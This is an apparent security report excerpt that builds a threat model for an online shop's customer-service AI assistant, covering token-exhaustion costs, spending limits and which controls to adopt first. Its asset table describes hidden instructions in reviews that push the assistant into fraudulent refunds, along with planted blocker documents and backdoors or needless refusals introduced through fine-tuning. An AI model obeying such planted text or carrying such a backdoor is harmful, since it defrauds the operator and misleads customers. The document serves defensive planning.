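OWASP (2026), a non-profit security foundation, moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth place to sixth in the August edition of its risk ranking, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Invicti, a security vendor, reports that this entry now focuses on reasoning models and on requests that cost the operator far more than the sender. None of the ten categories listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* is about insiders, though an insider could exploit several of them, including data and model poisoning.

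OWASP's ranking also shows that the incident record does little to establish which risks matter most. Prompt injection ranks first despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti reports that practitioners' votes fully matched the incident data on only one of the ten entries.

### A threat model for a customer-service assistant

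Suppose an online shop with 200 employees has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. The shop fine-tuned an open model on past conversations and pays a cloud host by the token to run it. The assistant retrieves product manuals, shop policies and customer reviews, and has tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds.

The service handles 5,000 conversations a day. If each uses 6,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 600 output tokens at $10 per million, a conversation costs 1.8 cents and the service costs $90 a day.

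To find the insiders that the classifications leave out, the shop can list everyone and everything with each capability on NIST's list, including employees, contractors and programs. The table shows the result for nine assets.

| Asset | Who can reach it | Likely attack or failure | Cost to the attacker | Loss | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | The host's staff | Outage | None, since it is usually an accident | Every conversation until the host recovers | Order pages and a phone line that need no model |
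| Website | Anyone online | Flood | Low with hijacked devices | The assistant, perhaps the whole shop | Network filtering |
| Token budget | Anyone who can open a chat | Needlessly long answers | Almost nothing | Up to $1,080 an hour per account | Limits on tokens and spending |
| Key to the host | Developers, or someone who breaks into their server | Stolen access | One break-in | Up to the account's full quota | Spending limit enforced by the host |
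| Documents | Support staff and customers who write reviews | Blocker document | One review | No answer to one question | Checks on new documents |
| Refund tool | The assistant and anyone whose text it reads | Hidden instruction to pay refunds | One message or review | Fraudulent refunds | Refund limits outside the model |
| System prompt | Three employees | Careless or malicious edit | Minutes, and the risk of dismissal | Bad answers for everyone until someone restores the prompt | Approval by a second person |
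| Fine-tuning | Support staff and a contractor | Backdoor or needless refusals | Days of work, and legal risk | Hidden harm, then retraining | Records of who supplied the data |
| Weights and chat logs | Engineers and the host | Copying | Minutes, and legal risk | Customers' private data | Few accounts with access, all logged |

The shop's weights are worth less than an AI laboratory's, because anyone can download the model the shop started from. The shop therefore doesn't need RAND's highest security levels. But Vassilev and colleagues review attacks that recover personal information from a model's training text, so the shop should guard the weights as carefully as its customer database.

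It is safest to assume that a hidden instruction will eventually work on the refund tool. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume this whenever a model reads untrusted text. The shop's payment system could block any refund larger than the customer's order, refer refunds above $50 to an employee, and stop automatic refunds once they total $1,000 in a day. The daily limit matters because an assistant can issue hundreds of small refunds in an hour.

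Besides a second host, the shop should have a fallback that needs no model, even if it only lets customers track orders and request a call. If each host is down 0.5% of the time and they fail independently, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But the failures on 3 September overlapped, and access to several providers did not protect Cursor.

### Why a limit on requests is not enough

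Suppose the shop lets each account send 60 requests a minute. An account that sends the maximum and gets 200-token answers uses 12,000 output tokens a minute. An attacker who gets 30,000 tokens per answer uses 1.8 million, or 150 times as many, without exceeding the limit. At $10 per million tokens, the hourly cost rises from $7.20 to $1,080.

The attack has an even larger effect on memory, because longer answers also take longer to finish. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second for each user and one request arrives every second. An answer of 200 tokens takes 4 seconds, so 4 answers run at once. An answer of 30,000 tokens takes 600 seconds, so 600 run at once.

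A running answer is on average half finished. Leaving aside the requests themselves, the server's cache has to hold

4 × 100 = 400 tokens with short answers, and

600 × 15,000 = 9,000,000 tokens with long ones.

The second number is 22,500 times the first, which is 150 squared. At 131,072 bytes per token, the long answers would need about 1.2 terabytes of memory. A server with less than that would start queuing or evicting requests, and the choice of scheduler would then begin to matter.

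An operator can instead limit tokens by reserving the maximum for each answer in advance and returning what isn't used, much as Khan's library does with money. If the maximum is 1,000 tokens per answer and the allowance is 12,000 a minute, an attacker can get 12 full-length answers a minute, which cost 12 cents. An honest user with 200-token answers could still make 60 requests a minute, provided no more than 12 run at the start, before any tokens have been returned.

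That allowance still doesn't count input. If the account sends a 100,000-token document with each of 12 requests a minute, the input costs $2.40 a minute, 20 times as much as the output. The shop should also have a spending limit that covers input, output and tool fees together. A spending limit doesn't cap memory use, so whoever runs the server should separately cap the tokens in progress. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend a cap on pending tokens for similar reasons.

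A spending limit for the whole service can turn an attack that runs up the bill into a denial of service. Suppose the shop sets a limit of $300 a day but doesn't limit individual accounts. An attacker who spends $18 a minute uses up the budget in 17 minutes, and the assistant goes offline for the rest of the day.

The shop can prevent this by also limiting each account to 20 cents a day, enough for 11 ordinary conversations. Honest customers use $90 of the daily budget, so an attacker would need 1,050 accounts to use up the other $210. If each account costs 10 cents to open, the first day's attack costs $105. The second day costs nothing if the accounts still work, so the shop should give new accounts a smaller allowance and investigate those that reach it repeatedly.

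### Which controls to introduce first

The table ranks eight controls by how many threats each limits per day of work in the first year. The days of work are rough guesses for a small team and exclude supplier fees.

| Control | Days of work | Threats it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions for staff and the assistant | 5 | Six: stolen key, planted documents, fraudulent refunds, bad prompt edits, poisoned training, copied files |
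| Token and spending limits | 2 | Two: long answers, stolen key |
| Network filtering | 1 | One: flood |
| Fallback without a model, and saved earlier versions | 5 | Four: host outage, exhausted budget, bad prompt edits, poisoned training |
| Approval by a second person | 5 | Four: planted documents, fraudulent refunds, bad prompt edits, poisoned training |
| Alerts on spending, refusals and file access | 20 | Six: long answers, stolen key, planted documents, fraudulent refunds, bad prompt edits, copied files |
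| Second model host | 15 | One: host outage |
| Search for backdoors in the weights | 20 | One: poisoned training |

The estimate for approvals is about 43 hours a year, based on five changes a week that each take ten minutes to review. Permissions limit most insider threats at once.

Counting threats gives a common flood and a rare backdoor equal weight. Based on the public record, network filtering and the fallback should probably move to the top, since they address the kinds of failure that have taken AI services offline. Token and spending limits should come next because the attacks they stop are cheap to launch, followed by permissions. A larger company should repeat the ranking with its own numbers. For a company that had trained an expensive model from scratch, for example, controls on copying weights would deserve much more than a sixth of the credit for one row.

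Searching for backdoors comes last because it takes a lot of work and may miss a backdoor that is there. The shop would do better to record where its fine-tuning data came from, which it needs to do anyway to handle customers' personal information.

### When controls conflict

An account limit that hinders an attacker also hinders a hotel manager who might need more than 11 conversations in a day to track forty orders. The shop could give larger allowances to customers with a long purchase history, which would help the hotel manager but also make established accounts more valuable to steal. A limit per internet address would be worse for some honest customers, because everyone in an office may share the same address.

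Monitoring employees can catch a thief, but most of the people it flags may be innocent. Suppose one employee in a thousand steals data each year, and an alarm flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff. Among the shop's 200 employees, it would flag about two honest people every year and one thief every five or six years. If managers treat each alarm as an accusation, employees will soon stop trusting them and may become less willing to report their own mistakes.

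The company can reduce this harm by monitoring sensitive files instead of employees' general behaviour. A record of who opened the weights file is useful after a theft and doesn't reveal anything about an employee's private messages to managers. Employees should know what the company records, and someone other than their own manager should investigate alarms.

Reviewers also add insider risk, because they need access to what they review. If five people can read customers' conversations and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing that access in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.5%. Adding 20 reviewers to look for attacks raises it to about 2.5%. The review is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the added access is expected to cause.

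Many reviewers can work with less access. Someone approving a change to the system prompt needs to see the old and new text, but no customer data. Someone checking why the assistant refused a request may need that conversation, with the name and address removed, but not the customer's whole history. The reviewer's access can expire when the case closes. The shop should add the reviewers to the table's list of people who can reach the chat logs, and recheck the list whenever a new control gives someone more access.
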